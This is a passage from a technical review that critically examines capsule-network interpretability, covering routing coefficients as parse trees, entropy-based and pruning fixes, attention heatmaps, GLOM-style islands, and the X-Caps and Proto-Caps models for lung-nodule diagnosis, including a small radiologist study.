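| Mitterreiter and colleagues, best routed network | CIFAR-10 | 79 | 79 |

Mitterreiter and colleagues list 21 architectures for AffNIST, a dataset of transformed digits, and uniform routing scored higher in every one, by 3 to 8 points. When Paik and colleagues trained on centred digits and tested on shifted ones, the 2017 algorithm reached 96.4% and uniform routing 99.0%. *RobCaps* (2023) found little difference between DeepCaps with and without dynamic routing on transformed images. Any robustness capsule networks have doesn't come from matching parts to wholes separately for each image.

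On CIFAR-10, Mitterreiter and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that uniform routing does better. Routing did better in 19 of the 21 architectures they list and tied in the other two. Three of the uniform networks hardly learned, with accuracies between 13% and 21%. The list favours routing somewhat because it consists of the networks that did best with routing, but it doesn't show an advantage for uniform coefficients.

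Overlapping digits are the other exception, and the most relevant to parse trees, because two objects compete for the same strokes. Sabour and colleagues had already found fewer errors with three routing passes than with one. Gu and Tresp found no benefit, but they give the accuracy with routing only as 95%, which matches the published 2017 result and may not come from a new run. The later paper trained both versions under the same conditions and found that routing raised accuracy by about 3 points. It attributes this to greater modelling capacity, and accuracy on the training images rose by a similar amount. Correct assignment of strokes to digits would also explain the gain, but accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

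### Coefficients that follow the decision

Even if one network can learn to do without a tree, another trained with routing may still rely on its tree. To test this, Paik and colleagues trained networks on smallNORB with routing, then fixed the coefficients only for testing. Accuracy went from 91.1% to 91.4% with the 2017 algorithm and from 91.2% to 91.6% with EM routing. These differences are well within the variation between runs, so the networks did equally well without the trees they had been trained with.

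This is strong evidence against explaining those networks by their coefficients, with two reservations. First, the capsules sat on top of ResNet-34, a deep CNN that may have done most of the classification, and for the 2017 algorithm the CNN's features were averaged over all positions first, so a primary capsule couldn't represent a part in a particular place. Second, equal accuracy doesn't prove that the network gave the same answer for each image, since it could have made the same number of mistakes on different images.

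In a second experiment, on MNIST, Paik and colleagues compared two simple ways of choosing a class. One chose the class whose votes had the strongest sum before the final routing began, and the other chose the class with the largest total of coupling coefficients afterwards. Both were correct for 95.75% of the images, and only one was correct for another 1.75%. The class that was ahead before routing nearly always received the largest coefficients. A large coefficient may therefore result from a decision that the votes had already settled, but explaining the decision by its routing path treats the coefficient as a reason for it.

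The size of a coefficient also depends on how long the procedure runs. Paik and colleagues rewrote the update as

$$c_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \frac{c_{ij}\,e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k c_{ik}\,e^{a_{ik}}}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the agreement between the vote of capsule $i$ and the output of capsule $j$. Each update multiplies the ratio of two coefficients by the exponential of the difference in agreement. Suppose a capsule has two possible parents and its agreement with the first is higher by a constant 0.5. After two updates its coefficient towards that parent is 0.73, and after nine it is 0.99. In a real network the lead also grows, because a stronger link pulls the parent's output closer to the vote.

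The coefficients stop changing only if each capsule has just one link left or agrees to exactly the same degree with every parent it is still linked to. Paik and colleagues found that ten passes left most links near 0 and a few near 1. This looks more like a parse tree, but the extra sharpness comes from repeating the procedure without new evidence from the image. With the 2017 algorithm on CIFAR-10, accuracy was also lower after ten passes (86.5%) than after two (88.9%).

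Gu and Tresp explain the success of uniform routing by arguing that training can build the coefficients into the matrices. If $c^*_{ij}$ is the best coefficient and $\mathbf{W}^*_{ij}$ the matrix that goes with it, then

$$\sum_i c^*_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}^*_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i = \sum_i \mathbf{W}'_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathbf{W}'_{ij} = c^*_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}^*_{ij}$$

so a network without coefficients can compute the same thing. But the matrices are the same for every image, and the coefficients are supposed to change. A single matrix can replace a coefficient exactly only if the coefficient is constant across images. The equation therefore describes a network whose routing is static, like the CIFAR-10 network with a routing rate of 0.06. If links really changed from image to image, it wouldn't apply, which may be why routing helps when digits overlap.

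They also argue that training makes little use of the coefficients. The gradient that passes through them is roughly proportional to the gradient that ignores them, so treating the coefficients as constants during training has almost the same effect. On CIFAR-10, doing so lowered accuracy only from 74.6% to 74.3%. Training therefore does little to directly improve how well the coefficients describe the image.

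Coupling coefficients are therefore a poor basis for explaining a decision about most single-object images. They may still matter for overlapping digits. Researchers could test this by keeping a trained network's votes, making the coefficients equal, and checking for each image whether the predicted classes change.

Some researchers still interpret the coefficients as contributions. *CapsFake* (2025), which describes a detector for AI-edited images, plots the coefficients of visual, text and frequency capsules over a test set. The visual coefficients lie in a narrow range, from 0.0018 to 0.0030, and *CapsFake* interprets their high peak as a sign of strong and consistent contributions. But the peak shows only that many of the values are similar. The text coefficients reach 0.005, higher than any visual coefficient, and neither set of coefficients measures the size or direction of the votes.

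### Other capsule designs

Mitterreiter and colleagues concentrated on the 2017 algorithm, but expected other designs with a softmax over the higher capsules to have similar problems. *Vanishing Activations* (Everett, Zhong and Leontidis, 2023) tested EM routing, variational Bayes routing and self-routing. Variational Bayes routing, like EM routing, clusters the votes, but it accounts for uncertainty in the clusters. In self-routing, a small trained network predicts each capsule's coefficients from that capsule's own output, without using agreement.

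They trained each type with one to ten convolutional capsule layers between the primary and the class capsules, for 50 epochs, on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, smallNORB and ImageWoof (photographs of ten dog breeds). In general, deeper networks had more dead capsules, and networks with more dead capsules had lower accuracy. In the worst example, a ten-layer EM network on ImageWoof began with a mixture of active and inactive capsules, but by the end of training all were dead and accuracy was 11.9%, close to chance. In a three-layer EM network on MNIST, the capsules stayed alive and accuracy reached 98.7%. Extra layers harmed self-routing networks least, but didn't improve them either.

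Everett and colleagues present this as extending the earlier findings about parse trees, but they measured only activations and accuracy. They didn't measure how routing varied between images, whether capsule lengths stayed stable when the viewpoint changed, or how the networks performed with uniform coefficients. Their results extend the finding about dead capsules to other designs but don't test the two assumptions about parse trees in those designs.

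Their definition of a dead capsule can also include useful ones. A capsule counts as dead if its average activation over all images and positions is 0.01 or less. Suppose a capsule detects a dog's nose and is fully active at exactly one position on a 10-by-10 grid in every image. Its average is 0.01, so it counts as dead, even though it does what a part detector should do. This can't explain the networks whose accuracy fell to chance, but it makes the smaller counts less reliable.

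Sahu and Altahhan (2024), in *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning*, reproduced the problem with dynamic routing on CIFAR-10. A network with 20 capsule types of 8 dimensions reached 76.2% accuracy with six intermediate layers. With seven, every intermediate capsule was dead and accuracy dropped to 10%. In the six-layer network, the share of dead capsules kept rising during training while accuracy stayed near 76%. A network can therefore lose much of its supposed parse tree with little change in accuracy.

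But the collapse depends on the size of the layers. Sahu and Altahhan found that a network with 10 capsule types instead of 20 still worked with 30 intermediate layers. Even the failed network recovered to about 79% accuracy when they pruned its convolutional layers and retrained it. These results weaken Mitterreiter and colleagues' conclusion that dead capsules limit depth in general. However, adding layers brought little benefit in the networks that didn't collapse. With 10 capsule types, accuracy was 73.9% without intermediate layers and 73.5% with ten. The extra layers allowed for more hierarchy, but there was no sign that the network had learned a useful one.

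## Changing the routing to get a readable structure

If ordinary routing doesn't produce a parse tree, a different routing rule or training objective might. Several groups tried to fix this problem before Mitterreiter and colleagues documented it, mostly by pushing the routing towards a single parent for each capsule. Others dropped routing and looked for the explanation in another quantity the network computes.

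### Distance in place of the scalar product

In *Training Deep Capsule Networks*, Peer, Stabinger and Rodriguez-Sanchez (2018) require that each capsule in a parse tree have one parent and that the tree change with the input. To check for a single parent, they take each lower capsule's largest coupling coefficient and average it over all capsules and images. To check for change, they compute each coefficient's standard deviation over a batch of images, keep the largest value for each lower capsule, and average those.

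They applied both measures to the MNIST network that Sabour and colleagues had trained. Its average largest coefficient was 0.11. An even split among ten classes gives 0.10, so a typical primary capsule sent its output almost equally to every class. The standard deviation was only 0.008. Training could have produced votes long enough to concentrate the output on fewer classes, but it had not done so in this network.

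Peer and colleagues blame the scalar product. It grows with the length of the vote, so training can raise it by enlarging the vote matrix, without bringing the vote any closer in direction to the parent's output. Their replacement, dynamic deep routing, scores each link by the distance $d_{ij}$ between the vote and the output:

$$b_{ij} = t\,d_{ij} \qquad\text{with}\qquad t = -\frac{\ln\bigl(0.9\,(J-1)\bigr)-\ln 0.1}{0.5\,\bar d}$$

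Here $J$ is the number of possible parents and $\bar d$ is the mean distance. The factor $t$ is negative, so nearer parents get higher scores. With ten parents, $t$ is about $-8.8/\bar d$, and a parent at half the mean distance gets a coefficient of 0.9 if the other nine are at roughly the mean distance. Each higher capsule then averages only the votes whose coefficients are at least $1/J$, so badly fitting votes can't shift its output.

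With this algorithm, the average largest coefficient in the same architecture rose to 0.73 and the standard deviation to 0.23. In a network with two extra capsule layers, Peer and colleagues also tried running the standard algorithm for longer. After 5,000 training steps, they measured these values between the two extra layers:

| Routing | Passes | Average largest coefficient | Standard deviation |
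|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Standard | 5 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Standard | 7 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Standard | 11 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Dynamic deep | 3 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The new links are clearly sharper, but much of the sharpness comes from the choice of $t$. Because $t$ adjusts to the mean distance, only relative distances matter. A parent at distance 0.01 with nine others at 0.02 gets as strong a link as a parent at 0.5 with nine others at 1, even though in the first case the vote fits all ten parents almost perfectly.

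High scores on both measures don't show that the network has found parts either. Suppose every primary capsule sends its whole vote to the correct class. The average largest coefficient is then 1 and, with ten equally common digits, the standard deviation is 0.3. This network would score better than dynamic deep routing on both measures, but its tree would show only the classification.

Averaging the votes also has a drawback, because the length of a capsule no longer reflects how many parts support it. In the 2017 design, twenty agreeing votes produce a longer vector than two, but averaging them with equal coefficients removes this difference.

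The new algorithm did make deeper networks trainable. With four extra capsule layers, accuracy on MNIST never rose above 10% under standard routing at any learning rate Peer and colleagues tried, but it reached 87% with dynamic deep routing. That is still poor for MNIST, although 5,000 training steps may have been too few.

### Capsules with a visible trigger

A sharp link explains little if nobody knows what the capsule at its lower end detects. In *Increasing the Adversarial Robustness and Explainability of Capsule Networks with γ-Capsules*, Peer and colleagues therefore added a condition on the capsules themselves. A γ-capsule should be active exactly when a certain feature is present in the image, and the feature must be "γ-robustly useful", meaning that its correlation with the correct class stays at or above γ even after an attacker makes the most damaging pixel changes allowed within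 a fixed limit. A few isolated pixels may predict a class, but an attacker can alter them much more easily than a feature such as a sleeve, which a person can also recognise.

To obtain such capsules, they trained a network on attacked images with scaled-distance-agreement routing, a further development of dynamic deep routing. They then measured how much the network's structure varied within a single class and across all classes. With this routing, the structure varied less within a class than across all classes, as it should. With the 2017 algorithm and EM routing, it varied equally within and across classes, so the variation had little to do with the class.

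One way to find out what activates a capsule is to generate an image for it. The method starts with random pixels and changes them over 1,000 steps to bring the capsule's length close to 1, with a small penalty on bright pixels. It repeats this from 60 random starts and averages the five best results. It needs no decoder, and nothing forces the result to look like a natural image.

For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, many of the generated images looked like the right item. In a network with the 2017 routing, by contrast, a few scattered pixels were enough to bring every class capsule to a length of 0.99. In the first hidden layer, one capsule responded to the upper part of a pullover with long sleeves, and two others to the body of a garment without arms. Another responded to the torso that T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts have in common.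 A parse tree needs reusable parts like these. But two of the capsules that Peer and colleagues describe responded to a whole object.

The images also exposed mistakes. After 5,000 training steps, the capsules for shirts and sneakers had no recognisable image. The network had not learned shirts, and misclassified all 997 in the test, but it classified 760 of 989 sneakers correctly. Peer and colleagues concluded that it used the sneaker capsule as a "none of the above" class that responds to arbitrary input. A decoder trained on the same network still drew a sneaker, so anyone who relied on reconstructions would have missed the problem. The "none of the above" explanation isn't certain, because the network classified none of the shirts as sneakers. It classified most of them as coats, T-shirts or pullovers, which do resemble shirts.

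This is better evidence about individual capsules than a high coupling coefficient, but it doesn't establish that the routing is responsible. Peer and colleagues observe that robustly trained CNNs learn similar filters. The same procedure can generate images for any unit of a CNN, so isolating the effect of the routing would require comparing the network with a CNN and with a capsule network under standard routing, all trained identically on attacked images. A generated image also shows only that a pattern is enough to activate a capsule, not what activates it in ordinary photographs, which may include other patterns.

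### Entropy as a training target

Another way to get one parent per capsule is to penalise every other outcome during training. The penalty uses the entropy of the coupling coefficients of capsule $i$:

$$H_i = -\sum_j c_{ij}\log_2 c_{ij}$$

If a capsule splits its vote evenly among four possible parents, each coefficient is 0.25 and contributes $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the whole vote goes to one parent, the entropy is 0. If 70% goes to one parent and 10% to each of the others, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, much closer to the value for an even split than to the value for a single parent.

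In *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning*, Venkataraman and colleagues average this entropy within each layer and include the sum over all layers in the training loss. They tested the effect on a task close to the original motivation for capsules. Their networks learned to tell faces from animals, nearly all with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then swapped the positions of the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth in the test faces. The parts were all still present, but a network that checks how they fit together should give a lower score for "face".

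They used two capsule architectures, A and B. The entropies below are totals over the layers, and 5.0 corresponds to equal coefficients.

| Network | Entropy | Score, normal faces | Score, scrambled faces | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard routing | 2.29 | 0.730 | 0.646 | 12% |
| A, entropy loss, gradually increased | 0.004 | 0.727 | 0.546 | 25% |
| A, scaled-distance-agreement | 2.73 | 0.730 | 0.632 | 13% |
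| A, equal coefficients | 5.0 | 0.727 | 0.714 | 2% |
| B, standard routing | 2.09 | 0.730 | 0.679 | 7% |
| B, entropy loss, weight 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.714 | 0.391 | 45% |
| B, entropy loss, weight 0.8 | 0.0002 | 0.725 | 0.484 | 33% |
| B, entropy loss, gradually increased | 0.005 | 0.729 | 0.591 | 19% |
| B, scaled-distance-agreement | 2.47 | 0.730 | 0.702 | 4% |
| B, equal coefficients | 5.0 | 0.729 | 0.719 | 1% |

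Networks with equal routing coefficients classified normal images just as well as the others but barely reacted to scrambled faces. Networks with an entropy loss reacted most. This is some of the best evidence that routing can do what its designers intended. Venkataraman and colleagues use it to answer the finding that uniform routing doesn't reduce accuracy. They argue that a network may need routing to detect how the parts are arranged, even if it can classify images without it.

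But the link between entropy and sensitivity is looser than they suggest. Among the three networks of architecture B with an entropy loss, the drop ranges from 19% to 45%, and the network with the lowest entropy has the middle value. The most sensitive network was also the least accurate. Its accuracy averaged 96.6% and varied widely between runs, so it may have just been more fragile. Swapping features also leaves seams and resized patches in the image. A useful control would be to cut out the eyes and mouth and paste them back in their original places. If the score also fell in this control, the networks would be reacting to the editing.

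The entropy loss usually reduced accuracy only slightly on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, one architecture scored 91.09% without it and 91.08% when its weight was increased gradually, while the total entropy fell from 8.98 to 0.03. A large fixed weight could do more harm, and it reduced the same architecture's accuracy to 73.7%.

The same architecture can classify photographs almost equally well with a sharp tree or with hardly any tree, so accurate classification doesn't require a sharp one. Someone who reads the sharp tree as an explanation needs separate evidence that this particular network depends on it, such as a fall in accuracy when all its coefficients are made equal after training.

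The results also weaken the case for the earlier fix, scaled-distance-agreement routing. It had higher entropy than the standard algorithm in both face architectures. On smallNORB, it lowered one architecture's accuracy from 94.3% to 63.1% without making the links much sharper.

### Counting trees

A network can reach zero entropy by sending each capsule's vote to the same parent in every image, but then the links are sharp and the tree never changes with the input. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, an early version of *Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything*, measure variation across images instead. They round the coefficients to as few levels as accuracy allows, then count each distinct string of rounded coefficients towards the predicted class as one tree.

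If $P(s)$ is the share of a class's images that have string $s$, the entropy for that class is

$$H = -\sum_s P(s)\log_2 P(s)$$

and the final figure averages this over the classes. A trained MNIST network had 974 different trees for the digit 0, which means that nearly every 0 in the test set had a tree of its own.

Renzulli and colleagues reduce the number by pruning. During training, they shrink weights that have little effect on the loss and eventually remove them. If this removes the whole matrix between a primary capsule and a class, the capsule's vote for that class is always zero, so its agreement score stays at its starting value. The coefficient then changes only when the capsule's scores for other classes change, so it fluctuates less.

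On MNIST, pruning removed 85.5% of the parameters and left accuracy at 99.56%. The average entropy fell from 9.53 to 4.16, roughly the difference between 740 equally common trees per class and 18. The number of distinct trees varied a lot between digits, from 9 for the digit 9 to 310 for the digit 8. Results on other datasets, without and with the method, were:

| Dataset | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Entropy without | Entropy with |
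|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.5% | 92.6% | 8.64 | 4.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4% | 79.3% | 6.26 | 4.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.5% | 54.0% | 5.18 | 3.15 |

The reduction in trees disappears if the capsules and decoder are trained together. Renzulli and colleagues think this is because a class capsule then has to encode more information about the image. They avoided the problem by training the capsules first, then adding a decoder and leaving the capsules unchanged. The redrawn digits still varied in readable ways, so a network can have both few trees and readable dimensions, but only if the capsules never learn from the reconstruction error.

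Overlaying all the images that share a tree helps show what the tree stands for. Some of the overlays for 7 and 9 show parts in particular places, while those for 0 show differences in rotation and position. A 0 has the same parts after it moves, so a tree that changes with the movement doesn't represent those parts. This happens partly because the counting method treats neighbouring capsules of the same type as different parts.

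Fewer trees also don't necessarily mean better ones. After a single round of training, the MNIST network had an entropy of only 1.83, because its coefficients had hardly moved from 0.1. A network with uniform routing scores exactly zero. The measure rewards an absent tree as much as a stable one, whereas the entropy of a single capsule's coefficients rewards a frozen tree as much as a responsive one. The differences are easiest to see for one capsule with four possible parents:

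| What the capsule does | Entropy of its coefficients in one image | Entropy of its patterns across images |
|---|---|---|
| Always splits its vote evenly | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Always sends its vote to the same parent | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Sends its vote to a random parent | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Sends its vote to the whole that its part belongs to, each equally often | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The random capsule and the one that works correctly get the same values. To tell them apart, we need to know what part the capsule detected and what that part belonged to in the image, which is why designs such as *ParseCaps* tie capsules to named concepts.

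The method also improved accuracy on AffNIST, but not by simplifying the trees. In networks whose training stopped early, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.8% while the entropy barely changed, from 8.64 to 8.45. Pruning probably helped there by reducing overfitting, as it does in other networks.

*Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* extends the approach to networks with several capsule layers. It rounds the coefficients in every layer but computes the entropy only for the last one, so low entropy doesn't show how the lower layers route, where strokes would have to be combined into loops. Layers without image positions can't be shown as heatmaps, so the thesis draws them as diagrams. It shows a capsule's outgoing links only if at least one incoming coefficient exceeds a threshold, so the resulting tree still depends partly on the analyst's choice of threshold.

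*Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything*, in the version published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025, aims to make capsules focus on the object of interest and describes the result as fewer trees within a class. Pruning clearly reduces the number of trees. Whether the capsules focus on the object depends on what the remaining links mean, which counting can't establish.

### Attention instead of routing

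Gu and Tresp drop the parse tree and try only to identify which image regions support a class. Their graph capsule network, GraCapsNet, treats the primary capsules of each type as a graph whose nodes are positions in the image, with 144 nodes on MNIST. The connection strength between two nodes depends only on their distance, so the graph is the same for every image and does not parse the image. The graph lets the attention on each node depend on its neighbours.

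Let $\mathbf{x}^l_i$ be the transformed capsule of type $l$ at position $i$, and $a^l_{ij}$ the attention that class $j$ gives it. For each type and class, the attention weights sum to 1 over the positions. With $L$ types, the class vector before squashing and the heatmap are

$$\mathbf{s}_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l\sum_i a^l_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}^l_i \qquad\qquad E_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l a^l_{ij}$$

GraCapsNet's decisions depend on attention by construction, because all classes draw on the same vectors $\mathbf{x}^l_i$. If the attention were uniform, every class would have the same vector and the same score, and the network couldn't classify anything. Coupling coefficients don't have this role in the 2017 design, where each class has its own vote matrices, so the classes still differ when all coefficients are equal.

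The heatmap still does not show exactly how the network reached its decision. It leaves out the vectors, so a position can look important even if its vector is short or the vectors of different types cancel there. It also shows only one class at a time, while the choice between two classes depends on how their attention differs. The decomposition that gives exact contributions in the 2017 network would also work here.

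In Gu and Tresp's examples, the heatmaps highlight the handles of bags, the gap between trouser legs, the wings of planes and the noses of dogs. Their noise-patch test used patches of 5 by 5 pixels and scored each map by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(f(X^{(0)})-f(X^{(k)})\bigr)\right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the class score, $X^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ patches, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. A high value means the score fell quickly. The attention maps beat four gradient-based methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one), and smoothed versions of both. Grad-CAM was not among them.

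The patches may explain why integrated gradients did worse than a random order on Fashion-MNIST. About 31 non-overlapping patches cover a 28-by-28 image. A random order spreads the patches out and quickly destroys most of the image, while a method that gives neighbouring pixels similar ranks keeps covering the same area. Attention maps are coarse and should also suffer from this overlap, so their good result is more impressive than the other methods' poor results suggest. But the noise creates images unlike any in the training data, which may partly explain a falling score.

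GraCapsNet was at least as accurate as the 2017 design, with fewer than half as many parameters. It scored 99.5% on MNIST, against 99.4%, and 82.2% on CIFAR-10, against 74.6%. Producing a heatmap takes about half a forward pass, whereas the smoothed version of integrated gradients takes 500 forward and backward passes. However, GraCapsNet loses the part-whole structure. It can show that the handle mattered for recognising a bag, but no unit represents the handle as part of the bag.

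### Islands instead of links

Hinton's GLOM keeps the hierarchy but has no links to route. At every location in the image, the network holds a column of vectors, one for each level from small parts up to the whole scene. It repeatedly updates each vector by combining its previous value, predictions from the levels above and below, and a weighted average of the vectors at the same level in other locations. Vectors that are already similar get more weight, so locations on the same object should settle on the same vector. These matching vectors form an island, which serves as a node of the parse tree. A small island belongs to the larger one that covers the same locations at the next level. A drawback is that every location on a face stores its own copy of the vector for the face. Hinton presented GLOM as an idea about representation, not as a working system.

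*Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* introduces Agglomerator, a working image classifier built along these lines. Its part-whole maps show which patches of an image have similar vectors at each level. These patches form islands, which are small at the lower levels and merge into larger ones higher up. A reader can see the boundaries between islands without choosing a threshold for coupling coefficients, but deciding whether two vectors are similar enough to belong to the same island still takes judgement.

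The merging is weaker evidence for parts than it appears, because averaging similar vectors pulls them together at every update, so some islands would form and grow whatever the image contained. The design also doesn't guarantee that each small island lies entirely inside one larger island, as a tree requires. Comparing the islands with human-drawn outlines of parts would test whether the islands are parts. Testing whether they explain the classification would require an intervention, such as replacing one island's vectors and measuring how the class scores change.

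## Capsules trained to stand for named concepts

Developers can decide before training what each capsule will stand for, whereas in the designs described so far, people had to work this out afterwards by looking at pictures. Some developers train each capsule to match human ratings of a property, such as how round a lung nodule is. Others connect each capsule to a known source of data, such as the soundtrack of a video. A capsule's assigned name may still be inaccurate, and the named property may not determine the network's decision.

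### Radiologists' ratings and X-Caps

A lung nodule is a small spot on a CT scan that may be cancerous, and radiologists judge it partly by its appearance. *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) describes X-Caps, a capsule network based on these judgements. The data come from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of more than 1,000 CT scans. At least three radiologists had rated each nodule in the study from 1 to 5 for malignancy and for six attributes: subtlety (how hard it is to spot), sphericity, margin (how sharp the edge is), lobulation (bulges), spiculation (spikes) and texture (how solid it looks). Excluding nodules with an average malignancy rating of 3 left 646 benign and 503 malignant ones.

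The lower layers follow the 2017 network. Above them, six attribute capsules with 16 dimensions each replace the ten digit capsules, and each capsule's length gives the score for its attribute. A final layer computes the malignancy rating from all 96 numbers in these capsules. A decoder redraws the nodule without its background.

LaLonde and colleagues changed the routing because the attributes aren't mutually exclusive. A nodule can be both solid and spiky, so a primary capsule shouldn't have to choose between those parents. Their "routing sigmoid" sets each coefficient separately:

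$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\exp(b_{ij})+1}$$

A primary capsule can now send nearly its whole vote to all six attributes. The paper says the starting scores are 1 because no routing could take place if they were 0. But by this formula a score of 0 gives a coefficient of 0.5 and a score of 1 gives 0.73, so votes would reach the attribute capsules in both cases. X-Caps also drops the assumption that each part belongs to one whole, and its explanation consists of the attribute scores, not a parse tree.

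For malignancy, the network learns to reproduce the spread of the radiologists' ratings as well as their average. Training heavily penalises uncertain predictions when the radiologists agreed, and also penalises confident ones when they disagreed. This gives users a measure of confidence based on how much experts disagree about similar nodules.

X-Caps predicted malignancy with 86.4% accuracy. Its accuracy on the attributes ranged from 71% for lobulation to 93% for texture. The original capsule network, without attribute training, reached 77.0% on malignancy. HSCNN, a three-dimensional CNN that also predicts attributes before malignancy, reached 84.2%, and the better of two CNNs without attributes reached 87.1%.

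LaLonde and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the original reports, and the comparison with HSCNN is unsound because the two models were scored differently. An X-Caps prediction counts as correct if it is within one point of the radiologists' rating, so a 3 ("undecided") is correct for a nodule rated 2 and for one rated 4. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2023) lists HSCNN's results as binary accuracy, which allows no such tolerance. X-Caps's apparent lead on sphericity, 85% to 55%, therefore doesn't show that capsules capture it better than a CNN does.

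Accuracy on malignancy fell to 80.7% with the usual softmax routing, to 80.3% without the decoder, and to 83.1% when the network learned only the average rating. None of these ablations removed the attribute labels, so they don't show what the labels contributed. LaLonde and colleagues also found that training often failed when it started from random weights.

They argue that X-Caps reveals the exact contribution of each attribute to a diagnosis. If $\mathbf{v}_n$ is the capsule for attribute $n$ and $\mathbf{w}_{mn}$ holds its weights for malignancy rating $m$, the score of that rating before the softmax is

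$$z_m = \text{constant} + \sum_n \mathbf{w}_{mn}\cdot\mathbf{v}_n$$

The terms add up exactly, but each belongs to a whole capsule, and only the capsule's length is trained to match the attribute. Suppose the sphericity capsule had two dimensions, with malignancy weights of 1 and −1. The outputs (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) have the same length, so they give the same sphericity score, but the first raises the malignancy score by 0.6 and the second lowers it by 0.6. The capsule's direction could encode size, brightness or anything else that helps predict cancer. LaLonde and colleagues propose varying a capsule's dimensions and redrawing the nodule to see what changes. This may show what else the capsule encodes, but not how much of it the malignancy layer uses.

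### Prototype images in Proto-Caps

Gallée and colleagues noted another weakness of X-Caps, which is that users have to trust attribute scores that may be wrong. Their network, Proto-Caps, therefore shows a picture of a training nodule with each score. It has eight attribute capsules, adding internal structure and calcification to the six in X-Caps, and learns two prototype vectors for every possible rating of each attribute.

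Training pulls a nodule's capsule towards the nearest prototype with the correct rating and pushes it away from prototypes with other ratings. If $\mathbf{o}_a$ is the capsule for attribute $a$, $P_a$ the set of prototypes with the correct rating and $A$ the number of attributes, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_a \min_{\mathbf{p}\in P_a}\|\mathbf{o}_a-\mathbf{p}\| \qquad\qquad L_{\text{separation}} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_a \min_{\mathbf{p}\notin P_a}\max\bigl(0,\; d_{\max}-\|\mathbf{o}_a-\mathbf{p}\|\bigr)$$

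The separation loss has no effect on prototypes farther away than $d_{\max}$. Every ten rounds of training, the program replaces each prototype with the most similar capsule vector from a real training nodule and stores that nodule's image.

For a new nodule, Proto-Caps finds the nearest prototype for each attribute and reports its rating. It then predicts malignancy from the eight prototype vectors rather than the nodule's own capsules, according to *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024). This largely closes the gap in X-Caps. Each attribute has only 8 to 12 prototypes, so its capsule can pass on at most 3.6 bits of information, and two nodules with the same eight prototypes must get the same malignancy score. The pictures shown to the user therefore identify everything the final step depends on.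 They don't show why the network picked one of the two prototypes with the same rating, and the reason could have nothing to do with the attribute.

Proto-Caps reached 93.0% on malignancy by the same lenient measure. Accuracy was 93.9% when the prototypes were ignored during classification and 93.7% when they were never learned, so this stricter form of explanation lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attribute labels mattered even less for the diagnosis. Accuracy on malignancy was 92.4% both with labels for 10% of the nodules and with no labels. Because the capsules can support a diagnosis equally well with or without names, an accurate diagnosis doesn't show that the names are right.

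Gallée and colleagues expected the prototypes to expose mistakes. If the network labels a smooth nodule "spiky" and shows a spiky prototype beside it, the user should become suspicious. They report a strong relationship between correct attributes and correct diagnoses, based on a logistic regression with an accuracy of 0.93. But since 93% of the diagnoses were correct, always predicting "correct" would have been just as accurate.

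### Six radiologists and 36 nodules

The 2024 study tested whether the explanations help radiologists. Six radiologists from the University Hospital of Ulm, four with more than nine years of experience and two with three years or less, each assessed 36 nodules with advice from Proto-Caps. For 12 nodules they saw only the model's malignancy prediction, for 12 they also saw attribute scores, and for 12 they saw scores and prototype images. Gallée and colleagues chose the nodules so that half the predictions were wrong. The radiologists rated each nodule's malignancy, how certain they were and how much confidence they had in the model.

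When the model was right, the radiologists were more accurate the more explanation they saw. When it was wrong, scores alone made little difference to their accuracy, but they were less accurate with scores and prototypes than with no explanation. Fuller explanations barely changed their confidence in correct predictions but tended to raise their confidence in wrong ones. The prototypes thus made wrong predictions more persuasive, the opposite of the effect hoped for in the 2023 paper.

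The radiologists' opinions would not have revealed this. Five of the six said that the attribute scores helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Several described the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of the criteria to check. But they recognised the danger of relying too much on the model, especially for beginners.

The study is small, with only six wrong predictions at each level of explanation, or 36 answers across all the radiologists. The levels also used different nodules, some of which may have been harder. The radiologists saw a single flat image with fixed contrast and no patient history, which may have made them more willing to follow advice. The model was wrong far more often than it would be in normal use, so the study doesn't show whether the gains from correct advice would outweigh the harm from wrong advice. Nothing in the study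 is specific to capsules, and attribute scores and example images from a CNN might be just as persuasive.

### A deeper tree with a concept layer

*ParseCaps* tries to combine named concepts with a tree of several levels. It follows Peer and colleagues in requiring that parent capsules be fewer and larger than their parts, and that each part have one parent. Many deep capsule networks instead have more capsules in higher layers and keep their size fixed.

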